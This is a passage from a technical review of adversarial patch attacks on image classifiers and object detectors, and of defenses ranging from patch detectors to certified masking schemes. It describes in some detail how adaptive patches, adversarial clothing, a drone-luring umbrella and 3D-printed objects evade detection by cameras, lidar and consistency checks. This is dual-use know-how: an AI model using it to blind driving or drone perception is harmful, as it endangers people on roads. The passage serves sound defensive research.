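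In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) applied ten patches to ImageNet and COCO photographs and added three types of noise to the test images. A patch combined with noise did far more damage than a patch alone. ResNet-50's accuracy was 60.9% with just a patch and 12.5% with a patch and impulse noise, which consists of scattered extreme pixels. The noise itself caused some of this drop, but the attack success rate also rose, from 7.0% to 30.3%.

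They then trained simple classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones, using features extracted by larger networks. When the test images contained the same patch as the training images, one of these classifiers was at least 99% accurate on COCO with features from VGG16. Features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, gave 86% to 95% but generalized better to new patches.

### Are complex defenses robust or just hard to attack?

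Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. SAC was easy to bypass, despite the good results its designers reported. An attacker could get past Local Gradient Smoothing by adding a smoothness term to the patch's objective. PAD was largely unaffected, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet.

They give two explanations for why some defenses survived. The first is that complex or random pipelines make useful gradients hard to compute. PAD depends on SAM and on differences in meaning between regions, while DIFFender's diffusion model behaves differently on each run. The second, which they apply to Jedi and Zmask, is that these defenses target properties a patch needs in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses high entropy or over-activation also weakens the attack.

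The first explanation should worry anyone planning to rely on PAD or DIFFender. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* was largely about defenses that looked robust because their gradients were missing or random. Attackers can use BPDA to handle missing gradients, and they can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs. In PAD's case, the attacker may also have run short of computing time. At 30 seconds per image, an attack needing 10,000 passes through the pipeline would take about 83 hours on the same hardware.

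Making an attack slow and computationally intensive does protect against some attackers, but it is a weaker form of protection because it may disappear when somebody finds a faster approximation of the pipeline. Showing that PAD is robust would require evidence that the attack stays ineffective with far more computation, and that attacks which don't need PAD's gradients also fail.

The second explanation is more promising because it is about the patches themselves. If every effective patch has high entropy, a better optimizer won't help the attacker. But the evidence for this is mixed. As described in the last section, patches optimized against SpaNN also evaded Jedi much more often than the Jedi paper reported.

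### Adversarial clothing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first tested patches of different sizes against Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), a defense that limits how large a network's internal values can get. At the usual patch size, AP for detecting people was at least 53.0 with FNC and 37.3 without it. When they made the sides of the patch 1.5 times as long and optimized it against FNC, the defense no longer made a significant difference.

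A person carrying a large board would attract attention, so the team printed adversarial patterns on a shirt and trousers. They optimized the pattern on a 3D model of a person, seen from many angles, against three versions of the Faster R-CNN object detector. One had no defense, one used FNC, and one had been trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Two people then wore the clothes and turned around in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no box around the person that was both confident and accurate enough.

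| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 64.8% |
| IDBD (entropy and image gradients) | 69.5% |
| Universal Defensive Frame | 81.3% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 87.5% |
| APE (internal features) | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% |
| FNC | 98.4% |

The same clothes worked against all nine defenses, although the team had optimized the pattern against only two. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to compute gradients through a defense to beat it. Complexity thus seems a less reliable protection, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test PAD, Zmask or DIFFender.

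With SAC or NAPGuard, the attack success rate was the same as with no defense for all four sets of clothes in the study, probably because neither defense found the pattern at all. In a digital test with random, harmless patterns on the clothes, SAC also reduced AP from 88.5 to 48.5, so it removed clothing that posed no threat.

Jedi had done better in the digital test, where it had the highest AP of the nine defenses against this pattern. The researchers think it did well there because the 3D rendering was unrealistic.

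These results don't show that the defenses would fail against a small sticker. A full outfit covers most of the person it hides, which is well outside the threat model most of these defenses were built for. The attacks were less successful when the person was viewed from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. Limiting the patch's size appears to help even defenses that don't explicitly use that limit.

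### Combining two kinds of defense

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), a method meant to protect against both adversarial patches and adversarial clothing. ASD uses a wavelet transform to measure how sharply an image changes at several scales, comparing neighboring pixels, then neighboring blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, then blocks of 4 by 4. It blurs any region where the contrast exceeds a threshold and passes the image to an adversarially trained object detector. It repeats this with different numbers of scales and merges the resulting boxes, because a pattern's scale depends on how far away the person is.

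The blurring is meant to handle strong patterns, and the adversarial training faint ones. The mathematical argument for this is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet measurements of the change at scale i can't exceed 2ⁱε. They conclude that an attacker who keeps these measurements low can make only faint changes, but this is the converse of what they proved, and it isn't true in general. For example, a plain gray square has no internal contrast at any scale, yet it can differ greatly from the pixels it covers.

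They tested something close to this case by restricting the patch to a narrow range of gray values that ASD would not flag. This reduced the AP of an ordinary detector with ASD to 58.8, so a patch can do harm without strong contrast. With the adversarially trained detector, AP was 92.7. The most effective attack on the combination penalized high wavelet values and reduced AP to 88.0.

The team also ran adaptive attacks on older defenses, each combined with the same adversarially trained detector. The table gives AP for detecting people in digital tests.

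| Added defense | Cardboard patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| SAC | 55.5 | 9.0 | 26.1 | 41.0 |
| Jedi | 72.0 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| NAPGuard | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| ASD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

SAC barely helped, which supports Zheng and colleagues' finding that it is easy to bypass. Jedi and NAPGuard helped against the two patches but hardly at all against clothing. This fits a modest version of the claim about universal properties, that an attacker needs a conspicuous pattern only when confined to a small area.

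ASD did best in every column, but its designers also designed the attacks on it. In the attack that penalized high wavelet values, they fixed the weight on hiding at 1, whereas the SpaNN team had tried a range of weights. A better-tuned attack might reduce ASD's scores considerably.

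## Do several frames, viewpoints or sensors expose a patch that one image hides?

The defenses described so far examine one image at a time. But a car or drone films the same object for several seconds, sometimes with more than one camera, and may also carry radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker optimizes a patch to make a particular model err on camera images. The resulting wrong label may conflict with the object's motion, its surroundings or another sensor's measurements.

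A detector that looks for such conflicts works mostly with the vision model's outputs, so it doesn't need to recognize a patch. It should catch natural-looking patches, which trained segmenters often missed, as easily as noisy ones. Its success depends on whether the attacker can make the other evidence agree with the wrong answer.

### Comparing frames over time

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) detects attacks on video by reconstructing the current frame from earlier ones. It estimates the optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame, and shifts that frame's pixels to match. The resulting pseudo frame should look almost identical to the current frame. The vision model processes both, and a large difference between its outputs triggers an alert. AdvIT detected more than 95% of attacked frames, with almost no drop under the researchers'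 own adaptive attack.

AdvIT would probably miss a sticker. The attacks in those tests were faint changes to individual frames, and the formula for the adaptive attack lets the attacker alter only the current frame, so the pseudo frame is built from pixels the attacker never touched. A sticker appears in the earlier frames too and moves with the object, so the optical flow carries it to the right place in the pseudo frame and the model makes the same mistake on both frames. For object detection, AdvIT also compares only the positions of boxes, not their labels. A patch that turned a car into a pedestrian without moving its box would not affect the score.

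Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, make a similar objection to AdvIT and propose PercepGuard, which compares an object's label with its motion. A person's box is usually taller and narrower than a car's, and a person moves more slowly. The vision system already tracks each object by drawing a box around it in every frame, so PercepGuard describes the box in frame i by its center, height and width, bᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ, hᵢ, wᵢ). A recurrent neural network keeps a running summary g of the boxes so far and updates it with each new one:

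gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁).

The network predicts a label c′ from gᵢ, without access to the pixels. After a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alert whenever c′ differs from the object detector's label c.

Five frames were enough for the network to reach its full accuracy. Man and colleagues equate this to 0.17 seconds for a camera that records 30 frames a second. But their test videos had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered most of a second of motion.

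On BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos, PercepGuard raised a false alert on 5% of unattacked objects. The rate per scene is higher because a street scene contains many objects. If the errors were independent, a scene with ten tracked objects would produce at least one false alert about 40% of the time.

For the attacks, Man and colleagues tried to turn a car into a person, with full knowledge of the networks, by minimizing

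‖Δ‖ + 100·L_MC + 100·L_ST,

where Δ is the change to the video, L_MC is large when the object detector does not return "person", and L_ST is large when PercepGuard's network does not. An attacker unaware of PercepGuard drops the last term. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of the label changes that such attackers achieved. Against adaptive attackers, it caught 98.7% with patches of 20 by 20 pixels and 85.7% with patches of 60 by 60. The larger patch covers only about 2% of the frame, the usual bound in this field, but is big enough to hide a whole car from behind in most of the videos.

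PercepGuard was also tested on the road, by driving behind a vehicle with a 40-inch monitor on its back and displaying images and patches on it or projecting them onto it. It caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It caught all the adaptive patches, but these were equivalent in size to the 20 by 20 patches, which had nearly always failed to evade it in the digital test too.

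Other researchers have had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which introduces a competing defense, reports that PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) posed a more serious challenge. It attacked drones that follow a person by keeping the person's bounding box at a constant size. When the person opens a patterned umbrella toward the drone, the tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern. The box shrinks, as it would if the person were walking away, so the drone flies closer. To evade PercepGuard, the team constrained the false box to keep a person's proportions and optimized the pattern over a simulated approach so that it would keep working as the drone came nearer.

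In tests on video with the pattern added digitally, PercepGuard detected 60.7% of the attacks without these constraints and 2.8% of those with them, averaged over four trackers. The constraints made the attack slightly less effective on two trackers and more effective on the other two.

This attack was easier than making a car pass for a person, because the target really was a person and the attacker only had to change the box's size while keeping its behavior typical of a person. The umbrella also covered much of the body, and the test did not give PercepGuard the drone's own speed, which might have helped. Still, one fixed pattern produced motion that PercepGuard accepted as normal, so a sequence of frames alone does not guarantee that a patch's effects will be inconsistent.

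### Checking the scene and the viewpoint

In *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) checked an object detector's output against the way objects usually appear together. For example, a stop sign usually stands near a stop line or a street-name sign, while speed limit signs are rare at intersections. They represented each detected object as a "word" made up of its label and rough position, and each scene as a sentence, then trained a language model to fill in missing words. To check a new image, the system hides one object at a time, uses the language model to predict which objects would fit the gap, and raises an alert if the detected objects fit their context badly.

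The tests used COCO and a similar collection, PASCAL VOC, with attacks that changed an object's label, hid an object or created one that wasn't there. The measure was AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detector scored above 0.72 in most cases. At 0.72, it would rank the clean image as more suspicious 28% of the time, so any threshold strict enough to catch most attacks would produce many false alerts.

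The attacker in this test knew the object detector but was not trying to pass the language model's check. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) studies an attacker who does try to pass a context check. It represents context as a graph that links labels which occur together, and a scene passes if every pair of detected labels is linked. An attack succeeds only if it changes the chosen object to the target label and the full list of objects still passes. The attacker also has the context model and can use it to plan a list that will pass.

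A small patch on one object may not be able to change the labels of others across the scene, but the attacker often doesn't need it to, because a street with one more pedestrian and one fewer car still looks ordinary. Man and colleagues raise this problem with *Connecting the Dots* (2020), an earlier context check. From a single frame, it can't distinguish a person crossing in front of a waiting car from a vehicle ahead that the detector has mislabeled as a person. Context checks limit which wrong labels an attacker can use, and are probably most useful when the attacker needs a label that would be out of place.

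A second camera is of limited help because it films the same patch. It would expose a patch that works only in one exact position, but attackers who print patches optimize them for a range of viewpoints. Xie and colleagues varied the simulated camera direction by up to 5 degrees either way and rotated the umbrella by up to 20 degrees. If two cameras are mounted a meter apart on a car, their directions to an object 20 meters away differ by only about 3 degrees. Cameras on other vehicles or at the roadside would be more likely to expose a patch, since adversarial clothing was less effective when seen from the side.

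Another option is to run two different models on the same image. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compared the outputs of an object detector and a segmentation model, which outlines each object. A detection counts as consistent if both models find an object with the same label in roughly the same place. They calculated the share of each model's detections that were consistent and used the harmonic mean of the two shares as the score. A low score triggers an alert. Across 30 pairs of models, AUC was always above 85% and reached 99.9%.

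Those tests used faint whole-image changes, each optimized against only one of the two models. Some attacks made both models perform badly, but the models made different mistakes, so the check still worked. An attacker could optimize against both models to try to make their mistakes match.

Xie and colleagues attacked VOGUES, which compares a tracker's output with those of an object detector and a human pose estimator. They optimized one umbrella pattern against all three models, with a term in the objective that kept the estimated pose close to the person's pose before the umbrella opened. The share of attacked frames that triggered an alert fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. A plain umbrella with no adversarial pattern triggered an alert more often, 66.3% of the time, so an operator who raised the threshold to tolerate ordinary umbrellas would probably miss most of the attacks.

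### Comparing the camera with other sensors

If a patch makes the car ahead on a highway look like a pedestrian, the apparent pedestrian is moving at highway speed. PercepGuard can use this mismatch if it knows its own vehicle's speed. Man and colleagues added two measurements to each box: the vehicle's own velocity, from its speed sensor, and the object's relative velocity, from lidar or radar. They retrained the network on footage from the driving simulator Carla, then ran adaptive attacks with 60 by 60 patches in which the attacker could also falsify some sensor readings.

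| What the attacker controls | Share of label changes detected |
|---|---|
| Camera image only | 99.4% |
| Camera image and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera image and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

The false alert rate in the simulator was about 8%. The paper's abstract reports 99% detection under adaptive attack and 5% false alerts together, but those figures come from different tests.

The speed sensor contributed more than lidar, probably because the network can already estimate relative speed from how quickly a box grows or shrinks. According to Man and colleagues, tampering with a speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimeters of the vehicle, so an attacker with only stickers couldn't do it. But when the attacker controlled all three inputs, detection was worse than the 85.7% the basic version achieved with boxes alone. The comparison is rough because the footage was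 different, but it suggests that an extra input can help an attacker who controls it too.

Most research on combining sensors is about perceiving the road accurately rather than detecting attacks. The usual security argument for combining them is that a sticker changes an object's color but not its shape, so it can fool the camera while barely affecting lidar. This argument assumes that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by changing the object's shape instead of its surface, because shape affects both the camera's pixels and the points that lidar measures.

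The researchers started with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated what a camera and a lidar unit would record of it. Both simulations were differentiable, so they could calculate how moving each point on the object's surface would affect the final detection. Lidar systems often group points into cells, a step with no useful derivative, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation. The optimization then reshaped the cone until the combined camera and lidar system no longer detected it, though it still looked like a slightly worn or broken cone.

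The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time against the camera-lidar systems in the open-source driving platforms Apollo and Autoware. That held for three types of object, each tested in 100 real driving scenes. When the researchers drove toward a 3D-printed object, lidar-based detection missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup, the object evaded both camera and lidar detection at 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit an adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

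The attackers knew the details of the systems, and the miniature test is weaker evidence than a full-size one would be. The attack also hides an object the attacker made, which is easier than hiding someone else's truck. However, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes a simulated attack in which an object with a special shape and texture, placed on a vehicle, hid the vehicle itself from a detector that combined camera and lidar data.

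Camera and lidar work on different physical principles, but their errors are not necessarily independent when both observe the same object. Assuming that one sensor remains unaffected is reasonable if the attacker can only apply flat stickers, but not if the attacker can 3D-print an adversarial object.

A sensor that is not under attack may not help if the system gives its data too little weight. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers five systems that combine cameras with radar. Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded object detection and distance estimation. The study links this to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera. It recommends that future systems monitor whether the sensors' readings are consistent and adapt when one sensor becomes unreliable.

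### When would agreement amount to a proof?

Suppose a system labels an object separately from each of k sources of evidence, giving labels f₁ to fₖ. It returns a label only if all of them agree, and otherwise raises an alert. Suppose also that the attacker can't affect source j, and that source j gives the correct label, so fⱼ = y₀. If an attack makes any other source give a wrong label, that label disagrees with fⱼ and the system raises an alert. The attack therefore can't make the system return a wrong label.

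The defender doesn't need to know which source is clean, and the attacker can't change fⱼ however well they optimize the patch. This holds only if the clean source produces its label separately. PercepGuard feeds the clean speed reading into the same network as boxes that the attacker can influence, so the attacker can still affect the result, and the measured 99.4% detection rate is not guaranteed.

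The proof also requires the clean source to be sufficient to determine the right answer, which is harder to meet than it may seem. A sticker on a stop sign barely affects lidar, but lidar can't read the sign. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit point out that only the camera can read traffic signs or see the color of a traffic light. A sticker can't change the car's own speed either, but speed can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign, since neither moves. A stored map of road signs might be both clean and sufficient, but it would miss a temporary sign.

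The case for a second sensor is strongest when a flat sticker is meant to hide a solid obstacle. Lidar can detect the obstacle's shape without the camera, and the sticker hardly changes that shape. A certificate would still need a proven limit on how much the sticker can affect the lidar result, and lidar detection would have to be correct in the first place. Cao and colleagues note that a separate emergency brake, based on radar or ultrasound, might still stop a car that had failed to detect their cone. But they also cite a study in which the emergency brakes in popular vehicles failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

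Existing certificates don't cover patch attacks on systems that use several frames or sensors. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine camera and lidar against transformations such as rotating an object, but not against patches. *DetectorGuard* (2021) certifies detection against patches that hide objects, but only in single frames, and leaves video to future work.

Under the patch threat model, the attacker can't change the part of the image outside the square patch. A prediction based only on that part would be unaffected by the attack, and it would probably be sufficient for most images, since a patch covering 2% of the area usually leaves most of the object visible. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

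## How can hiding every part of an image in turn guarantee an alert?

A defender who doesn't know where the patch is can try every place it could be. The defender blanks out one part of the image, runs the classifier, restores that part, and repeats this with other parts until every possible patch location has been completely covered at least once. At least one of the resulting labels then comes from an image with the patch fully hidden. If the classifier still labels that image correctly, its label will differ from a wrong label on the full image.

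As in the case at the end of the last section, the attacker can't affect one of several sources of evidence, and the defender doesn't know which one. Here the sources are copies of a single image, each masked differently, and the defender can choose the masks to ensure that one copy is clean.

### Choosing the masks

A mask M is a grid the size of the image, with ones inside a square and zeros everywhere else. Applying it to an image x gives

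x_M = (1 − M) ⊙ x,

which is black inside the square and unchanged outside it. The classifier's label for this image, f(x_M), is a masked prediction. A mask covers a patch region P if the whole region lies inside the mask, so that M ⊙ P = P. Hiding only part of the patch isn't enough, because the visible pixels could still change the label. A covering mask set contains at least one mask that covers each allowed patch region.

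The simplest covering mask set has one patch-sized mask for each patch position, but a 32×32-pixel patch has 37,249 possible positions on a 224×224-pixel image. Slightly larger masks reduce the number of masks needed because each one covers many positions.

Consider a single row of 6 pixels, numbered 0 to 5, and a patch 2 pixels wide. The patch can start at any pixel from 0 to 4. A mask 3 pixels wide covers two of these starting positions, so three masks are enough, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3. In general, a mask m pixels wide covers m − p + 1 starting positions of a patch p pixels wide. If neighboring masks start s pixels apart, a distance called the stride, each mask has to cover s starting positions to leave no gap. The smallest mask that does this has a width of

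m = p + s − 1.

On an axis of n pixels, the patch has n − p + 1 starting positions. Dividing them among k masks gives the stride

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. These are the formulas that *PatchCleanser* uses.

For n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, there are 193 starting positions, so the stride is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it fits inside the image. Combining the six horizontal positions with the same six vertical ones gives 36 square masks.

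With masks of this size, 36 is also the minimum. A patch can start at row 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 or 165 and at any of the same columns, which gives 36 positions. Patches at any two of these positions together span at least 65 pixels along some axis, one more than a mask's width, so no mask can cover both. Covering all 36 positions therefore takes 36 masks.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same geometry using the patch's center. A mask covers a patch only if the patch's center falls within a smaller zone inside the mask, so the defender has to tile the image with these zones. The paper's formula gives 49 masks for this example because it allows for centers right up to the image's edge, although a patch that fits inside the image can't be centered there.

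The defender can choose k freely. The table shows what this does for a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image.

| Masks per axis (k) | Total masks | Mask side in pixels | Share of the image each mask hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 32.7% |
| 3 | 9 | 96 | 18.4% |
| 6 | 36 | 64 | 8.2% |
| 12 | 144 | 48 | 4.6% |
| 193 | 37,249 | 32 | 2.0% |

All five sets cover every patch position. Using fewer masks saves computation, but each mask then hides more of the image, which makes the object harder to recognize. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which applies such masks to classifiers that return several labels per image, therefore treats the number of masks as a computing budget and the patch size as the level of threat.

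### The alert rule and its proof

The detector classifies the full image and then every masked copy. It raises an alert if any masked copy gets a different label from the full image, and otherwise returns the full image's label. With 36 masks, this takes 37 runs of the classifier.

An image meets the agreement condition if all its masked predictions give the same label. The detector certifies a clean image x if all its masked predictions give the true label y₀. The central theorem is that this is enough to guarantee certified detection:

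*If f(x_M) = y₀ for every mask M in a covering mask set, then every harmful patched version of x triggers an alert.*

To prove it, take any patched version x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ z, where P is an allowed patch region and z is the attacker's content. The covering mask set contains a mask M that covers P. Applying this mask to x′ gives

x′_M = (1 − M) ⊙ (1 − P) ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ P ⊙ z.

Because P lies entirely inside M, the product (1 − M) ⊙ P is zero everywhere and the second term vanishes. For the same reason, (1 − M) ⊙ (1 − P) is just 1 − M. What remains is

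x′_M = (1 − M) ⊙ x = x_M.

The masked patched image is therefore identical to the masked clean image, and the classifier gives both the same label, y₀. If x′ is harmful, then f(x′) ≠ y₀, so the label for the full image differs from at least one masked prediction and the detector raises an alert.

The calculation doesn't depend on the attacker's content z, so the proof needs no assumption about what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the network, the masks and the alert rule, and has unlimited computing power. It also holds for any network design, as long as the same image always gets the same label. *CertVLA* (2026) uses the same covering property to defend models that use camera images to control robots, and notes that the property holds regardless of the patch's appearance.

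SAC's guarantee that it would blank the whole patch depended on its network's output on the attacked image, which the attacker could influence. The condition in this theorem concerns only the clean image, so the defender can check it in advance and an attacker can't affect whether it holds.

The check requires the true label, so the defender can certify only labelled images, such as those in a test set. The absence of an alert does not certify a new image, because the image could be a patched version of a clean image that would have failed the check. The defender can use the test set to measure the share of images that have the guarantee, but this share is a good estimate for deployment only if the images there are similar to those in the test set.

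The theorem doesn't require the classifier to label the full clean image correctly. If it gets that image wrong but every masked copy right, the detector raises an alert on the clean image and on all its harmful versions. This case is very rare. Zhou and colleagues found it in only 1 of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images.

### How one wrong masked prediction loses the certificate

Suppose a car photographs a sign with a speed limit of 50, and the detector uses nine masks. The grid shows the prediction for each masked copy of the clean image, arranged by the position of the mask.

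| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Middle | 50 | **80** | 50 |
| Bottom | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The central mask hides most of the digits, and the classifier wrongly guesses "80" even without a patch. An attacker would put the patch in the middle of the image. A 32 by 32 patch in the exact center would be covered only by the central mask, and completely visible in the other eight masked images and the full image. If the attacker can design a patch that makes the classifier return "80" for all nine of these, all ten labels agree and there is no alert.

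The detector would have raised a false alert on the clean sign because one masked prediction differed from the rest. The patch therefore removes both the alert and the correct label.

The attacker's options are still limited. A patch in the top left corner would lie under a mask that gives the correct label, so any wrong label on the full image would trigger an alert. Zhou and colleagues prove this in a separate theorem that applies to each mask individually. With nine masks of 96 by 96 pixels, only the central mask covers the patch at 63 × 63 = 3,969 positions, or about 11% of the total. The attacker also has to use the label "80", because any other wrong label would conflict with the prediction under the central mask.

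Losing the certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists, since a single patch has to fool the classifier on many differently masked images at once. But Zhou and colleagues often found such a patch. Using 32 by 32 patches, they defeated a detector with this alert rule on almost all the ImageNet images that had at least one wrong masked prediction, and on more than a quarter of such images in GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs.

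Traffic signs are a hard case because a small symbol in the middle often determines the label. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a network with ordinary training on 32 by 32 pixel GTSRB images, using 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels. The network was wrong about 3% of the time with a mask at the border, but 50% to 59% of the time with any of the four masks over the center. A single mask would therefore make at least 59% of the images fail the agreement condition.

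Some photographs have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues found two main types among the images they couldn't certify even with a more permissive method. Some contained several objects, so that hiding one led the classifier to name another. Others contained a single object that looked like something else when partly hidden.

### Minority Reports

This way of certifying detection comes from Minority Reports, a defense that McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020. The name refers to the minority of masked predictions that the attacker can't influence. The defense uses many more masks than it needs to cover a patch anywhere in the image, and combines their predictions by voting.

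For MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of 5 by 5, the defense slides a gray 7 by 7 square over the image one pixel at a time. The square has 22 by 22 possible positions, so the classifier makes 484 masked predictions, which the defense arranges in a grid. The square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, so wherever the patch is, each mask in a 3 by 3 block of neighboring masks covers it completely.

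In the simplest version, each 3 by 3 block in the prediction grid votes for a label if all nine predictions agree, and abstains otherwise. This gives a second grid of 20 by 20 votes and abstentions. The defense returns a label if all the votes are for it, and raises an alert if there are votes for two or more labels. A single wrong prediction on a clean image causes some abstentions but no alert, whereas the rule in the previous proof would raise one.

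The certificate requires every block to vote for the true label on the clean image. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one block is unaffected and still votes for the true label. If the patch produces votes for another label, the defense raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns the true label.

This argument fails if any prediction on the clean image is an abstention. The attacker can put the patch where the block that led to the abstention covers it, and then there may be no vote to contradict the wrong label. To be safe, the certificate assumes that the attacker fully controls every prediction made with any part of the patch visible.

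The full version relaxes the unanimity requirement. For each label, it takes the classifier's nine confidence scores in a block, discards the lowest and averages the other eight. The block votes for the label if the average is at least τ, a threshold such as 0.9. Discarding the lowest score lets a block with one wrong prediction still vote for the true label, so an isolated error doesn't necessarily prevent the image from being certified.

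Raising τ produces more abstentions, which reduces both false alerts and the number of certified images. McCoyd and colleagues show this with a clean digit for which most masked predictions were "3" but a cluster were "5". Under the unanimous rule, both labels got votes and the defense raised a false alert. With the soft rule and τ = 0.9, the cluster no longer voted, so the alert disappeared. But the defense could then miss a sticker in one of the areas that now abstained.

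The table shows this trade-off on three datasets, against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Threshold | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 92.4% / 43.8% | 93.9% / 42.0% | 99.4% / 64.2% |
| Medium | 90.6% / 62.1% | 93.0% / 69.4% | 99.0% / 75.8% |
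| Low | 78.8% / 77.6% | 85.4% / 84.3% | 95.1% / 94.9% |

Clean accuracy here is the share of unpatched images that get the correct label without an alert, so a false alert counts as an error. Zhou and colleagues use the term for the accuracy of the underlying classifier and report false alerts separately, which gives a higher figure for the same detector.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier without the defense was 92.5% accurate. With a high threshold, Minority Reports preserved almost all of that accuracy, but fewer than half of the images it handled correctly had a certificate. With a low threshold, about 98% of them did, but clean accuracy was nearly 14 points lower, probably mostly because of false alerts.

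McCoyd and colleagues compare these results with the earlier certified defense of Chiang and colleagues, which had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against patches of the same size. Minority Reports scores much higher on both, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier defense certified recovery, while Minority Reports certifies only detection.

### Training on occluded images

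McCoyd and colleagues also tried their defense with a classifier that had never seen occluded images during training, and found it "extremely ineffective". The proof was still valid, but it applied to very few images, because an image is certified only if it keeps its correct label under every mask. If each of 36 masked predictions had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only about 70% of images would be certified. Errors on the same image are usually related, so the share would be higher at that error rate, but a network that has never seen a gray square in the middle of an object is likely to be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

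They therefore hid a randomly placed square each time the classifier saw an image in training. They also gave the classifier a second input that marked the hidden pixels, and changed its layers to account for them. With these changes, its accuracy on complete images stayed at 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and fell only from 94.1% to 93.8% on Fashion MNIST.

Saxena and colleagues measured how much this kind of training can help on traffic signs. They hid two areas of each training image with masks from the defense's own set, favoring those near the center. With a ResNet-50 network, certified accuracy for recovery rose from 4.8% to 60.0%. Certified recovery requires correct labels with two masks at once, so the corresponding figures for detection would be higher. The training changed neither the masks nor the certification procedure, so the proof still applied.

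Training can't help, though, when a mask hides everything that distinguishes one label from another. This favors small masks, which hide less but require more runs of the classifier. Sliding a mask one pixel at a time, as *Minority Reports* does, is manageable for tiny images. On a 224 by 224 photograph, with a 34 by 34 mask against a 32 by 32 patch, it would take 191 × 191 = 36,481 runs. *PatchCleanser* reports 16.7 milliseconds per run for a vision transformer, so each photograph would take about ten minutes. The set of 36 masks would take less than a second, but each mask hides four times the area of the patch.

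## How was certified detection made to work on large images?

Minority Reports is too slow for large photographs because it moves its mask one pixel at a time. Han, Xu and colleagues reported in *ScaleCert* (2021) that it takes about 49 seconds per photograph on a V100, a data-center graphics processor, even with many masked copies processed in parallel.

Researchers have since found four ways to reduce the computation. They mask the network's internal features instead of the image, search only the parts of the image that influence the network most, drop pieces of the image from a vision transformer's input, or use fewer, larger masks. All four are meant to preserve the argument from the last section that at least one masked prediction must be free of the attacker's influence. But they also affect how well the classifier works on masked images, which determines how many images can be certified.

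### Masking features instead of pixels

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 first turns the image into a grid of features and then combines these into a label. The first step takes nearly all the computation. In PatchGuard++ (2021), Xiang and colleagues compute the features once and apply the masks to the grid, so each masked prediction repeats only the second step.

This works only if a patch affects a limited part of the grid. A feature's receptive field is the area of the image it depends on. ResNet-50's receptive fields are larger than the whole photograph, so a mask that hid a patch's influence would hide almost everything else too. PatchGuard++ therefore uses BagNet-33, a network with receptive fields of only 33 by 33 pixels.

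If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive fields are r pixels wide, and neighboring fields start s pixels apart, the patch can touch at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

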